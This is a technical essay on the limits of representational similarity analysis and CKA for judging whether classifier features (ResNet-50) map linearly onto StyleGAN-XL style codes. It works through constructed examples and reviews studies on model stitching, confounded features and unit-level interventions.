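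If every Euclidean distance in W is $s$ times the distance between the same two images in R, then a rotation, a shift, uniform scaling by $s$ and possibly a reflection map the points of R exactly onto those of W.

To see why, let $X$ and $Y$ again be the centred tables of classifier features and style codes, and $D^{(2)}_R$ the matrix of squared distances in R. The identity that links RSA to linear CKA, with the centring matrix $C$, gives the inner products from the distances:

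$$XX^\top = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,C D^{(2)}_R C.$$

The squared distances in W are $s^2$ times as large, so $YY^\top = s^2 XX^\top$. Inner products fix the length of every vector and the angle between any two, so after scaling by $s$ the two sets of points have the same shape and can differ only in orientation. If one pads the 512 coordinates of W with zeros to make 2,048, then

$$Y = s\,XQ$$

for some rotation or reflection $Q$. *Euclidean Distance Matrices* (2015) describes an algorithm based on the same identity, classical multidimensional scaling, which reconstructs a set of points from their distances alone. It also works with slightly inaccurate distances, and *Perturbation Bounds for Procrustes, Classical Scaling, and Trilateration* (2018) derives a limit on the resulting error. Distances that are all nearly proportional therefore give positions that nearly match. But a high correlation is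 a weaker condition, because it allows some distances to be far off.

Even a Pearson score of 1 doesn't guarantee that a linear map can take R exactly to W, because the score is unchanged when a constant is added to every distance. If three images lie at 0, 1 and 2 on a line in R, their distances are 1, 1 and 2. Adding 1 to each distance gives 2, 2 and 3, which are the sides of a triangle. If the images form this triangle in W, the RSA score is 1, but no linear map can turn three points on a line into a triangle. The best linear map from R explains 79% of the variance in W. A linear map from W to R is exact, since it only has to flatten the triangle onto a line.

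The exact result also covers only the images compared. A hundred images vary along at most 99 directions of R, so their distances contain no information about how the other directions relate to W.

### A perfect map with a score near zero

A simple model shows what an imperfect score can mean. Suppose that images differ in several independent properties, each normally distributed. Property $k$ has a spread (standard deviation) of $\sigma_k$ along its own axis in R and $\tau_k$ along its own axis in W, and the spread is zero in a space that doesn't represent the property. Let $u_k$ be the difference between two random images in property $k$, measured in standard deviations. The squared distances between them are

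$$d_R^2 = \sum_k \sigma_k^2 u_k^2, \qquad d_W^2 = \sum_k \tau_k^2 u_k^2.$$

Each $u_k$ is normal with variance 2, so $u_k^2$ has variance 8. Different properties are independent and add nothing to each other's covariance. The covariance of the two squared distances is therefore $8\sum_k\sigma_k^2\tau_k^2$, and their variances are $8\sum_k\sigma_k^4$ and $8\sum_k\tau_k^4$. The eights cancel, which leaves

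$$\mathrm{corr}(d_R^2, d_W^2) = \frac{\sum_k \sigma_k^2\tau_k^2}{\sqrt{\sum_k \sigma_k^4\,\sum_k \tau_k^4}}.$$

With many images, linear CKA has the same value in this model.

Now take two properties, with spreads of (10, 1) in R and (1, 10) in W. The formula gives

$$\frac{100\times 1 + 1\times 100}{10{,}001} \approx 0.02.$$

With ordinary distances, the correlation is about 0.05, even though a linear map takes R exactly onto W by dividing the first coordinate by ten and multiplying the second by ten. The map is invertible, so the two spaces contain the same information. The correlation is low only because differences in the first property dominate the distances in R, while differences in the second dominate those in W.

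### A high score with missing information

The opposite error is more serious for anyone who uses RSA to justify a linking network. Suppose that R and W share one property with a spread of 3, and that each has one further property of its own with a spread of 1. The spreads are (3, 1, 0) in R and (3, 0, 1) in W, and the correlation is

$$\frac{81}{\sqrt{82\times 82}} \approx 0.988.$$

The correlation between R and W is about 0.96 for ordinary distances. But 10% of W's variance comes from a property about which R contains no information, so no map from R, linear or not, can recover that property. If the shared property were the species of a fungus and the missing one the size of its cap, a network mapping R to W would produce images of the right species, but always with an average-sized cap.

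The missing part can be much larger if it is spread over many directions. If each space has 100 private properties with a spread of 0.5 each, instead of a single private property, the correlation is still $81/87.25 \approx 0.93$. But the shared property accounts for only 9/34 of the variance in W, so the best linear map explains just 26%. The gap arises because the formula uses fourth powers of the spreads, so the shared spread of 3 contributes 81 to the sums and each private spread of 0.5 contributes only 0.06. This case is plausible because W has 512 dimensions, and differences between classes could easily be the one large shared property.

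Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, derive the same effect for linear CKA. They replace one principal component of a data set with random noise of equal variance and compare the result with the original. If the components have variances $\lambda_i$ and component $k$ is lost,

$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \frac{\sum_{i\neq k}\lambda_i^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

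With variances of 9 and 1, losing the smaller component again gives 0.988. Normalised Bures similarity, a relative of CKA that doesn't square the variances, is 0.90. The angular Procrustes score, which is computed after rotating one space to fit the other as closely as possible, is 0.71.

Cloos and colleagues also started from random noise and adjusted it step by step to make it more similar to recordings from monkeys' brains. In one experiment, the monkeys had to attend to either the colour or the motion of moving dots. The synthetic data reached a CKA close to 1, but a decoder was still less accurate at identifying which of the two the monkey was attending to than it was with the recordings. That information lay in components with too little variance to affect the score much.

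High scores and good maps may coincide more often in trained networks than in these constructed cases. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) shows that kernel alignment, the family of measures that includes CKA, can bound the task error of two networks joined by a trained map. In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) go further and argue that the choice of similarity measure matters little for networks trained on hard tasks. They prove that if affine maps (linear maps plus a shift) connect two networks at each of two successive layers, and the task uses every unit in the earlier layer, then the units in that layer match one to one up to rescaling. However, the theorem assumes that the two networks are minimal solutions to the same task. ResNet-50 and StyleGAN-XL perform different tasks, and StyleGAN-XL's images don't determine the lengths of W's axes.

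### The linking network

Wehrheim and colleagues went on to fit the map itself. Their simplest linking network predicts a style code from the features of an image as $\tilde w = Ar + b$, and least squares chooses $A$ and $b$ to minimise

$$\sum_i \lVert w_i - Ar_i - b\rVert^2.$$

The matrix $A$ has 512 rows and 2,048 columns, or about a million weights. The fit used 5,000 pairs of features and codes from each of several classes.

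They then tested the map on newly generated images by running each through a full cycle:

$$w \to I \to r \to \tilde w \to \tilde I.$$

They measured the mean squared error between $w$ and $\tilde w$, and the difference between the images $I$ and $\tilde I$ in the feature space of MoCov2, a network trained without labels. Both were significantly smaller than for randomly selected images, and the error in W was close to zero. The paper shows the values only in plots.

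In their supplement, Wehrheim and colleagues repeat the test with 1,000 new style codes and add two more image measures, pixel distance and LPIPS. They also compare the linear map with two small neural networks, each with one hidden layer. One network minimises the same error in W, and the other adds a penalty for errors along the ten directions in which W varies most. For ResNet-50, all three maps did about equally well on every measure. This is decent evidence that a nonlinear map would gain little, and it is more direct than any evidence RSA can provide.

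DenseNet-201, the exception among the classifiers, might have features that relate to W less linearly, but Wehrheim and colleagues also note that it has the largest feature space of the four. A larger space gives the linear map more weights to estimate from the same number of images, so overfitting could also explain the difference.

The absolute quality of the linear map is harder to judge. An error close to zero is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of W. If every coordinate had a standard deviation of 0.1, a network that always predicted the mean code would have a mean squared error of only 0.01. Randomly selected images are also a weak baseline. The expected squared distance between two random codes is twice the variance of the codes, so always predicting the mean would halve the error of this baseline.

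With several classes, the baseline is even easier to beat. Suppose that 80% of the variance in W lies between classes and the random images come from all of them. A network that recognised only the class and returned its mean code would have a tenth of the baseline error. Wehrheim and colleagues' map seems to do better, since in their examples the pictures closely resemble the originals and changing one unit can alter a visible detail. But they don't report how much of the variation within a class the map predicts.

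LPIPS relies on a classifier, so it may be insensitive to the same details that ResNet-50 discards. Pixel distance doesn't have this problem, but it is sensitive to small shifts in position that hardly matter to a viewer.

### Measuring the error of the map

The proportion of variance explained on new images answers the question of a linear map more directly than RSA does. With $\hat w_i$ for the predicted code and $\bar w$ for the mean code,

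$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \lVert w_i - \hat w_i\rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert w_i - \bar w\rVert^2}.$$

In the three constructed cases, the best linear map from R to W has an $R^2$ of 1, 0.90 and 0.26, while the correlations of squared distances are 0.02, 0.988 and 0.93. Ranking the cases by correlation would therefore put the one with a perfect linear map last.

The reason regression handles the first case correctly is that it ignores the lengths of R's axes. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) writes the $R^2$ of a fit on its own training data in a form that makes this visible. For predicting W from R it becomes

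$$R^2 = \frac{\lVert Q_X^\top Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert Y\rVert_F^2},$$

where the columns of $Q_X$ are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the same space as the columns of $X$. Stretching an axis of R changes $X$ but not $Q_X$. The lengths of W's axes still count, because they determine how much each direction contributes to the error.

The map needs to be tested on images that weren't used to fit it, because with 2,048 predictors and 5,000 images, least squares explains about 41% of the variance in its training data even if the features and codes are unrelated. With 25,000 images it explains about 8%. On new images, the same overfitting makes the linear relationship look weaker than it is. If the features are normally distributed, the fitted map's mean squared error in predicting W is about 1.7 times that of the best possible linear map with 5,000 training images, and 1.09 times with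 25,000. A weak result from a small training set may therefore only mean that the fit needs more images, or ridge regression, which penalises large weights.

The direction of the map also matters. Because ResNet-50's features are a function of the style code, any error in a well-estimated linear map from W to R must come from curvature. Errors in a map from R to W can come from curvature or information that the classifier has discarded. If the map from W to R fit well but the map from R to W fit poorly, lost information would be the likely cause. Wehrheim and colleagues fitted only the map from R to W, which they need to generate images.

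One can test whether the map captures details as well as classes by computing $R^2$ within each class, with the mean code of the class in place of the overall mean $\bar w$. A map that only recognises classes then scores zero. Because this $R^2$ is still an average, it can be high even when the map fails on a direction with little variance. In the example with the fungus cap, $R^2$ is 0.90 overall, 1 for the species and 0 for the cap. Reporting the error for separate directions of W, or for measurable properties of the pictures, is therefore useful as well. Errors along directions that barely change the picture matter less, and one can use the generator's average metric to give them less weight.

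RSA needs no training and only a few hundred images, whereas fitting a linear map from 2,048 units takes thousands, so RSA is a reasonable way to decide which classifiers or layers to try first. But for ResNet-50 and StyleGAN-XL the regression is easy to fit, and its error on new images is better evidence than the RSA correlation of whether one space can be mapped linearly onto the other.

### How model stitching can mislead

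A linking network is closely related to model stitching, which joins the first part of one network to the last part of another through a small trained map. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) distinguishes two ways to train the map. Direct matching trains it to reproduce the activations that the second network would normally receive as closely as possible. Task loss matching trains it to make the combined network perform well, even if its output differs from those activations. The linking network uses direct matching, because it is trained to minimise the error in W.

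Early work treated successful stitching as a sign of similarity, and *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021) recommended it as a standard diagnostic tool. In *Model Stitching* (2023), Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues found that late layers of small ResNets could often be stitched to much earlier ones with high accuracy. They suspected that the map was finding different activations that happened to give the right answer, instead of reproducing the expected ones.

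Balogh and Jelasity (2024) tested this idea in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*. They trained ten ResNet-18 classifiers and ten small vision transformers on CIFAR-10, then checked how often each measure rated the correct layer as the most similar. The correct match for a layer is the layer itself when comparing within a single network, or the layer at the same depth when comparing two copies.

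| Measure | ResNet, same network | ResNet, two copies | Transformer, same network | Transformer, two copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 100% | 96% | 100% | 35% |
| Direct matching, error in activations | 100% | 93% | 100% | 25% |
| Direct matching, accuracy of joined network | 100% | 66% | 100% | 12% |
| Task loss matching | 64% | 35% | 24% | 10% |

Under task loss matching, a layer often scored as more similar to another layer than to itself. Balogh and Jelasity attribute this to activations unlike any the second network normally receives, and they trained detectors for such activations to test this explanation. This supports judging the linking network by its error in W as well as by the resulting pictures.

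Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, give more extreme examples. They trained one network to classify plain patches of colour and another to classify grey handwritten digits, then stitched the first to the second with a map trained to assign each colour to a digit class. The combined network classified the colours with 100% accuracy, although the patches contained no digits. Random vectors arranged in clusters and stitched into the later layers of an ImageNet classifier also reached 100%, compared with the classifier's 76% on real images.

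Smith and colleagues think stitching succeeded mainly because the inputs formed clear clusters, and accuracy did fall when they added more noise around each cluster. Clusters are easy to stitch because an affine map can send any set of points to any targets, as long as none of the points lies in the flat subspace through the others. In 2,048 dimensions this is possible for up to 2,049 points. A linear link could therefore send all 1,000 ImageNet class means in R to the correct means in W even if the two spaces arranged the classes in unrelated ways.

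Testing on new images of the same classes can't reveal this problem, because the map has already learned where each class belongs. A stricter test would fit the linking network on 900 classes and test it on the other 100. If it placed the new classes correctly, R and W would have to share some arrangement of classes that a linear map can express.

Smith and colleagues also joined the compressing half of an autoencoder trained on pictures of clothing to the reconstructing half of one trained on digits, and the combination produced digit-like images. This resembles the linking network more closely, since the output is a picture. However, Smith and colleagues chose which item of clothing to pair with which digit, in one version by matching the two sets of codes to each other. Wehrheim and colleagues could not choose their pairs, because each style code belongs to the image that produced it.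 A low within-class error on new pairs is therefore hard to explain without shared information.

Failed stitching is also ambiguous. Smith and colleagues point out that a suitable map might exist even if training didn't find it. Least squares avoids this problem because it directly computes the best linear map for its training data.

Another weakness of stitching is that it normally tests only one direction. In *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025) propose a test that also accounts for what the first network ignores. They start from random noise and adjust it until the first network represents it almost exactly like a real image. They then train the map on these artificial inputs and test it on normal images. If the second network responds to differences that the first ignores, the training examples conflict and the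 combined network performs worse. The new test distinguished between networks that rely on different cues, which standard stitching had rated as similar. Athanasiadis and colleagues also warn that direct matching can be too strict, because it penalises errors that later layers would ignore.

For R and W, a search for pairs on which the two spaces disagree could serve a similar purpose. Suppose it finds two style codes, $w_1$ and $w_2$, whose images look different but have nearly the same ResNet-50 features. A linking network receives the same input for both and must return the same code, so its average squared error on the two is at least

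$$\tfrac{1}{4}\lVert w_1 - w_2\rVert^2.$$

This limit applies to non-linear networks too. Such pairs would show directly which visible differences no linking network can recover from the classifier.

### Linear maps between generators

Experiments with several generators show that the success of a linear map can depend on its direction. *Comparing the latent space of generative models* (2022) found linear maps between the latent spaces of VAEs and GANs trained on faces. With StyleGAN, the linear relation held only for faces that it could generate, which excluded many photographs from the CelebA collection of celebrity faces.

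Badrinath and colleagues extended this work to five generators of CelebA faces: a GAN, a VAE, a VQVAE (a VAE whose codes come from a fixed list), a normalizing flow and a diffusion model. For the GAN, which follows the StyleGAN2 design, they used the codes after the mapping network, which correspond to W. They fitted each map to 9,000 images and tested it on 100 others. The flow and the diffusion model have latent vectors with 12,288 entries, more than the number of training images, so ordinary least squares could have fitted the training data perfectly even if the spaces were unrelated. They therefore used ridge regression for maps from these two spaces.

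Maps from the flow and the VQVAE produced faces close to the originals. Maps from the VAE and the diffusion model hardly did better than maps from a random encoder, which gave every image an arbitrary vector. Badrinath and colleagues explain that their VAE loses a lot of information when it encodes an image, and that the diffusion model's latent vectors are heavily noised images. Both explanations concern the space being mapped from, so a single score that is the same in both directions would be a poor summary.

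The random encoder is a valuable control because the GAN produced something that looked like a face even from its arbitrary vectors. A linking network for StyleGAN-XL could be tested in a similar way, by shuffling the classifier features within each class, fitting the map again, and comparing the new pictures with the old ones. The new pictures would presumably still be realistic and show the right breed, but they would no longer have the correct ears and poses.

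Badrinath and colleagues also trained linear classifiers to detect facial attributes from the latent vectors, then applied them to vectors translated from another space. The predictions agreed best for attributes related to gender. The team suggests that attributes are preserved in translation if they explain much of the variation between images or are evenly represented in the training data. That fits the constructed cases, in which a property with a large spread is shared and one with a small spread is lost. Five generators give 20 maps, counting both directions, which would be enough for a first test of whether RSA predicts the error of a linear map. Badrinath and colleagues report no RSA scores but have published their code.

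## Does a high correlation mean that the two networks use the same features?

A linear map with a low error would show that R contains much of the information in W. It wouldn't show that ResNet-50 relies on the properties that appear in the decoded pictures. There are four different claims one might make about R and W, and a high RSA score directly supports only the first:

- **Same geometry:** the distances between these images correlate across the two spaces.
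- **Same information:** whatever one can read out of one space for these images, one can also read out of the other.
- **Same features:** both spaces vary with the same properties of the image, such as ear length.
- **Same use:** the outputs of the two networks depend on those properties in the same way.

Suppose every long-eared dog in a set of pictures is brown and every short-eared dog is white. A network that responds only to ears and a network that responds only to colour will have the same geometry, and one can read both ear length and colour from either network. But the two networks use different features, and a single picture of a white dog with long ears would be enough to reveal the difference.

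The last two claims need care when one network is a generator. The generator makes an image from a style code, and the classifier computes its features from that image. Ear length is a feature of W if some change to the code changes ear length, and it is a feature of R if changing ear length in the image changes the activations. For generated images, R can't contain information that W lacks, because the classifier's features are a function of the style code. The two networks also can't strictly use a feature in the same way, since one outputs a label and the other outputs an image. At most, we can ask whether ResNet-50's label depends on the properties that the generator varies.

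### Properties that go together in the images

In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) give an example of one system that responds to an object's glossiness and another that responds to its overall shape. Balloons and light bulbs are alike in both gloss and shape, and dogs differ from light bulbs in both, so the two systems arrange these objects in much the same way. The researchers call this a "mimic effect".

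They produced this effect in VGG-16 classifiers. They trained one classifier on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs and another on the same photographs with a single pixel changed, at a location that depended on the class. They chose the ten locations so that the distances between them correlated with the distances between the classes in the ordinary network. The second classifier labelled pictures perfectly when the pixel was present and performed near chance when it was absent, while the ordinary one did equally well in both cases. On pictures with the pixel, the RSA score between the two classifiers was close to the score between two ordinary networks.

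Dujmović and colleagues argue that the classifiers didn't share a representation and differ only in the final step that reads it, because that wouldn't explain the effect of moving the pixels. The scores were much lower when the pixel locations were unrelated or negatively related to the ordinary network's geometry. All the scores were also low on pictures without the pixel.

The effect also appeared when the team compared networks with brain recordings. They put small patches on pictures that other researchers had shown to macaques, and chose the patch locations to match the representational geometry of the monkeys' inferior temporal cortex. A network that relied entirely on the patches matched the recordings as well as a network trained on ImageNet and on the unmodified pictures.

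These experiments are somewhat artificial, because Dujmović and colleagues designed the confound to fit a geometry they had already measured. They reply that categories in real data sets form hierarchies. For example, dogs and cats resemble each other in shape, colour and texture more than either resembles an aeroplane, so several properties will tend to produce the same arrangement without anyone planning it. They ran a further simulation with pixel locations based on such a hierarchy, and concluded from it that misleadingly high scores are plausible in practice.

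This is a real possibility for R and W. W's arrangement may mostly reflect colour and coarse shape, because the mapping network was trained only on tiny images. ResNet-50 may rely more on texture. *What shapes feature representations?* (Hermann and Lampinen, 2020) cites evidence that standard ImageNet classifiers prefer texture to shape. Foxes would still lie near dogs and far from trucks in both spaces.

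Computing RSA within each class removes confounds that depend on the class label, and would probably have exposed the pixel networks. It doesn't remove correlations between features within a class. For example, if the long-eared dogs of one breed also tend to be darker, a high correlation could still mean that one network uses ear length and the other uses color.

### Easy properties dominate the distances

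Even if two networks compute the same properties, some of those properties may hardly affect the distances. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to report two independent properties of a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy property was the value of one entry, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other entries was odd. The networks learned to report both perfectly on new lists.

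The team then measured how much of the variance in the penultimate layer each property explained. The easy property explained far more, and a plot of the two largest principal components showed two clusters determined by that property alone. The easy property's share of the variance kept growing long after the network had mastered it, especially while the network was learning the hard property. The gap narrowed but didn't close when the team trained the network on the hard property first.

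Part of the reason is that there are more ways to compute a hard property. For example, a network can decide whether exactly one of two inputs is on by checking that at least one is on and that they aren't both on, or by checking for each of the two acceptable combinations separately. These methods produce different intermediate results, which also take up variance. When Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on a hard property first and counted all the variance related to its inputs, the gap disappeared.

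A calculation shows what this can do to RSA. Suppose that networks A and B both compute an easy and a hard property, and network C computes only the easy one. In all three, the easy property has a spread of 3. In A and B, the hard property has a spread of 0.5, and each also has intermediate results of its own with a spread of 1.5. If all of these vary independently and follow normal distributions, the squared distances correlate at

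$$\frac{3^4+0.5^4}{3^4+0.5^4+1.5^4}\approx 0.94$$

between A and B, and at

$$\frac{3^4}{\sqrt{(3^4+0.5^4+1.5^4)\times 3^4}}\approx 0.97$$

between A and C. So A looks more like the network that can't compute the hard property than like the one that computes exactly what A does. Lampinen and colleagues report this ordering in trained networks as well: two networks that compute the same hard function can look less alike than either does to a network that computes a simple one.

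Hermann and Lampinen had also found earlier that networks trained to report both an easy and a hard property had representations most similar to those of networks trained on the easy one alone. Easy properties also produced more consistent representations across repeated training runs. Trained networks resembled an untrained network more than they resembled networks trained on a different task, which is another reason to compute the score between W and a ResNet-50 with random weights.

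Hermann and Lampinen tested how well a linear classifier could read an image's colour, shape and texture from the upper layers of untrained networks, including ResNet-50. Colour was the easiest to read, followed by shape and then texture. When two of these properties predicted the label equally well, training favoured the one that had been easier to read beforehand. This order differs from the preference for texture in ImageNet classifiers, so it probably depends on the images. Lampinen and colleagues warn that the architecture, optimiser and task can shift or even reverse the bias towards easy properties.

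A high within-class score for R and W could therefore come mostly from fur colour and framing, with ear shape contributing almost nothing. Both spaces could also contain ear shape and still get a low score.

### When geometry follows function

Networks that compute the same function need not have the same geometry. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, work out when they do for the simplest networks with a hidden layer. Such a network multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix $W_1$ to get the hidden activations $h$, then multiplies these by $W_2$ to get the output:

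$$h=W_1x,\qquad \hat y=W_2W_1x.$$

As with the style codes in W, an invertible linear change to the hidden activations leaves the output the same if the next matrix compensates for it. The activations can also change in other ways, because the hidden layer can contain information that the output weights cancel or ignore. Braun and colleagues show that the geometry of the hidden activations can therefore be almost anything. In one example, they arranged the activations of a set of items in the shape of an elephant without changing what the network computed.

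The geometry becomes unique if the network must also keep its weights small. Suppose the network has one unit per layer and has to multiply its input by 4. The weights $(w_1,w_2)$ could be $(2,2)$, $(8,0.5)$ or any other pair with a product of 4. The sum of their squares is 8 for the first pair and 64.25 for the second, and no other pair of positive weights has a sum as small as that of $(2,2)$. With many units, minimizing the sum of squares fixes the length of every axis in the hidden layer. The hidden activations can then differ only by a rotation or reflection, which doesn't affect the distances between them. A penalty on the hidden activations and the output weights also makes the geometry unique, but it's generally a different geometry.

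Robustness to errors in the weights also favours such solutions. If one adds independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to both weights in the example, the expected squared error for an input of 1 is

$$\sigma^2(w_1^2+w_2^2)+\sigma^4,$$

so for small $\sigma$ it is about eight times as large for $(8,0.5)$ as for $(2,2)$. Robustness to noise in the input doesn't have this effect, and neither does good performance on new data.

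Braun and colleagues then let networks drift through different solutions to the same task and computed RSA scores as they drifted. The scores stayed constant if both networks' norms were constrained to be small in one of these ways. If either network lacked such a constraint, the scores fluctuated unpredictably, whether or not the two networks computed the same function. RSA therefore tracks functional similarity only if something forces each function to have one particular geometry.

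The theory covers linear networks, but a demonstration by Braun and colleagues suggests that a non-linear network's hidden activations can also change without changing its predictions. They trained a network with 1,024 hidden units to classify handwritten digits. They then changed its weights until its activations for 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants, while its predicted labels for the whole training set stayed the same.

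Penalties on large weights are common in training, which may help explain why retrained copies of a classifier often have similar geometries. But this is no reason to expect R and W to match, because the two networks compute different functions.

Regression can be misleading too. In the same study, how well it predicted one hidden layer from another depended mainly on how much task-irrelevant information the first layer contained, and only slightly on whether the two networks computed the same function. This matters because classifiers keep some of that information. When Hermann and Lampinen trained networks to classify pictures by one property, the other properties became harder to decode but could still be decoded above chance. A linking network might therefore reproduce a dog's pose from R even if ResNet-50's label doesn't depend on pose.

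Equivalent networks can also have different geometries because of symmetries in the images. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, consider four units that respond to the angle of a stimulus. Each unit responds to half of the circle, and their preferred angles are 90 degrees apart. Turning all the preferred angles by the same amount loses no information, but turning them by 45 degrees raises the similarity between two stimuli 90 degrees apart from 0 to 0.5.

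They found the same effect in 1,000 networks trained to reconstruct rotated versions of a handwritten character. The more the preferred angles of two networks differed, the lower their CKA ($r=-0.91$), but the preferred angles had no clear relation to reconstruction error ($r=0.03$). The effect is probably small in wide layers with broadly tuned units. By their formula, the variation in similarity falls from 0.5 with four units to about 0.002 with 64. The variation stays large when units respond to only a narrow range of angles.

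An exact match between two sets of features doesn't show how later layers use them. If ResNet-50's final layer were replaced with one that outputs fur colour, R and its RSA score with W would stay the same. Sweeney (2026) proves a related result about training in *The Geometry of Updates*. Two tasks can have identical features and still require changes to the final layer in completely unrelated directions, so no measure based only on the features can predict those changes. The result applies to the final layer, not to every kind of learning. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* claims more broadly that standard similarity measures can't distinguish networks with the same internal circuits from networks that merely produce indistinguishable overall outputs.

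### Using a generator to find the shared features

One way to avoid these problems is to control the properties of the images. In *Grounding deep neural network predictions of human categorization behavior*, Daube, Xu and colleagues (2021) did this with a generative model that describes a face by its three-dimensional shape and surface texture. Fourteen people saw random faces from the model, six at a time. Each time, they chose the face most similar to a colleague they knew and rated the similarity from memory.

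The team trained five networks of the same basic design on about three million generated faces. Three learned to tell people apart, and one of these also learned to classify properties such as age and sex. The other two were autoencoders. One learned to reconstruct the input picture, and the other learned to reconstruct a frontal view of the same face. The team then fitted linear models that predicted each person's ratings from each network's activations.

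A network can predict a person's ratings well without relying on the same part of the face. Daube and colleagues therefore also predicted the ratings directly from the shape of the faces, and measured how much information about the ratings the two sets of predictions shared on the same trials. The autoencoders predicted the ratings best, and networks that predicted better also tended to share more information with the shape predictions. Adding the shape measurements to the autoencoders' activations didn't improve their predictions, so the activations already contained the relevant shape information. Texture didn't predict the ratings.

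But a much simpler model, a principal component analysis of the pixels, did almost as well. To tell the models apart, the team used the ratings to work out which parts of a face made it look like a particular colleague. They exaggerated those parts and generated new versions of the faces with the head turned 30 degrees to either side, the age raised to 80 or the sex changed. Twelve new people then tried to identify the colleagues. The autoencoder trained on frontal views came closest to people's performance overall. The pixel model did poorly when the viewpoint changed, which showed that its earlier success had depended on the particular set of pictures.

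No equally well-controlled model of dogs exists, but one could adapt the approach. Wehrheim and colleagues trained a segmentation model that marks nine parts of a generated dog, including the ears, snout and legs, and measures the area, brightness, smoothness, elongation and angle of each. One could fill a matrix with the differences in ear area between images of one breed, then remove the effect of those differences from the distances in R and W. If the within-class score fell, the two spaces would share information about ear area or something correlated with it. Repeating the test on other breeds and viewpoints would show whether the result depends on the choice of images.

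### Changing one unit and classifying the new picture

RSA is purely observational, whereas Wehrheim and colleagues also intervene on single units. After changing unit $k$ by an amount $\delta$ and decoding the altered features through the linking network $f$, they classify the new picture $I_p$ with ResNet-50:

$$r \;\to\; r+\delta e_k \;\to\; f(r+\delta e_k)\;\to\; I_p\;\to\;\text{new class probabilities},$$

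where $e_k$ is 1 for unit $k$ and 0 for all others. They did this for all 2,048 units, using 100 images from each of five dog breeds.

A unit counts as relevant to a breed if changing it shifts that breed's probability by more than 0.15 on average. Most relevant units were relevant to only one breed, but a few were relevant to several. Changing the unit shared by the most breeds altered visible properties such as colour and snout length, and could alter the predicted class. No single unit had much effect on Border Collies. Changing the same units had similar effects on Chihuahuas, Weimaraners and Pugs, which suggests that ResNet-50 encodes these three breeds in similar ways.

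Sampling error is unlikely to explain the relevant units. If the change in probability had a standard deviation of 0.3 across images, its average over 100 images would have a standard error of 0.03. The largest of 2,048 such averages would then be about 0.1 by chance.

The segmentation model measures what changed in the picture. Wehrheim and colleagues summarise the changes $x$ in the $k$ measurements with a sparsity score,

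$$s(x)=\frac{\sqrt{k}-\lVert x\rVert_1/\lVert x\rVert_2}{\sqrt{k}-1},$$

where $\lVert x\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute changes and $\lVert x\rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of their squares. With one measurement for each of the nine parts, the score is 1 if only one part changes, 0.79 if two change equally, and 0 if all nine do. Most units had low scores, but a few changed almost nothing except, say, the legs or the ears.

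This test gives better evidence about features than an RSA score because it examines individual units, identifies a visible property, and shows whether ResNet-50's output changes with the new picture. The main difficulty is that the altered activation reaches the classifier only after passing through the linking network and the generator, and both affect what the picture shows.

### What the linking network and generator add

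With a linear linking network $f(r)=Ar+b$, changing unit $k$ by $\delta$ changes the style code by

$$f(r+\delta e_k)-f(r)=\delta\,a_k,$$

where $a_k$ is column $k$ of $A$. The step in W has the same direction for every image and every class that the map covers. When a unit changes the cap in the same way across several kinds of fungus, this is therefore partly a consequence of using a linear map with a generator whose directions have consistent effects. It is weak evidence that the unit itself responds to cap size in all of them.

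The column $a_k$ is also hard to estimate if units are correlated. Suppose two units always have the same activation and some coordinate of W is twice that activation. The weights $(2,0)$, $(1,1)$ and $(0,2)$ fit the data equally well, but they predict quite different pictures if only the first unit changes. Real units are rarely identical, so least squares gives a definite answer, but it may be unstable. Refitting the map on new images would show which columns one can trust.

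A more basic problem is that the map fills in properties that the classifier represents poorly. For example, ear length and fur darkness might correlate at 0.6 in the generated images of a breed. Suppose one unit measures ear length exactly, and another responds to fur darkness mixed in equal parts with something unrelated. The best linear prediction of fur darkness uses both units, because animals with longer ears tend to have darker fur. Raising the ear unit by one standard deviation therefore lengthens the ears by one standard deviation and darkens the fur by 0.37 standard deviations. A viewer would conclude that the unit encodes both properties, although it responds only to ear length.

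Reclassifying the picture doesn't correct this mistake, because the fur unit responds to the darker fur, which may change the predicted class. The correlation comes from the generator, which may have learned it from photographs or introduced it. StyleGAN-XL's training also rewarded images that a classifier could recognise, so the generator may tend to turn an ambiguous style code into a typical member of some breed.

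A large change in class probability doesn't prove that the visible change mattered. Wehrheim and colleagues changed many units at once, by gradient descent, to turn a Pug into a Chihuahua. The probability changed abruptly where the predicted class switched, but the pictures just before and after the switch looked the same. Softmax accounts for some of this abruptness. When the difference between two class scores goes from −2 to 2, the probability goes from 0.12 to 0.88. Reporting the class scores as well as the probabilities would make it easier to see how much a visible change contributed.

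### Separating the unit from the generator

Several checks need only the networks that Wehrheim and colleagues already have. The simplest is to run the new picture through ResNet-50 and measure unit $k$ again. If its activation hasn't risen by about $\delta$, the picture doesn't show what the unit responds to. If many other units have changed too, the picture shows more than what unit $k$ responds to. These changes should be measured against the picture decoded from the unaltered features, because the linking network's error adds to the differences between the original image and the new one.

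One can calculate the unit's direct effect on the label without running a picture through the classifier. The final layer is a weighted sum, so raising unit $k$ by $\delta$ changes the score of class $y$ by exactly $v_{yk}\delta$, where $v_{yk}$ is the weight from unit $k$ to class $y$. If the score changes much more when the classifier processes the picture, the rest of the effect must come from other units or from unit $k$ changing by an amount other than $\delta$.

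Random steps in W of the same length as $\delta a_k$ are a useful control. If many of them also change the probability of a breed by 0.15, the result is little evidence about the unit, but if they rarely do, the direction $a_k$ has an unusually large effect on that probability.

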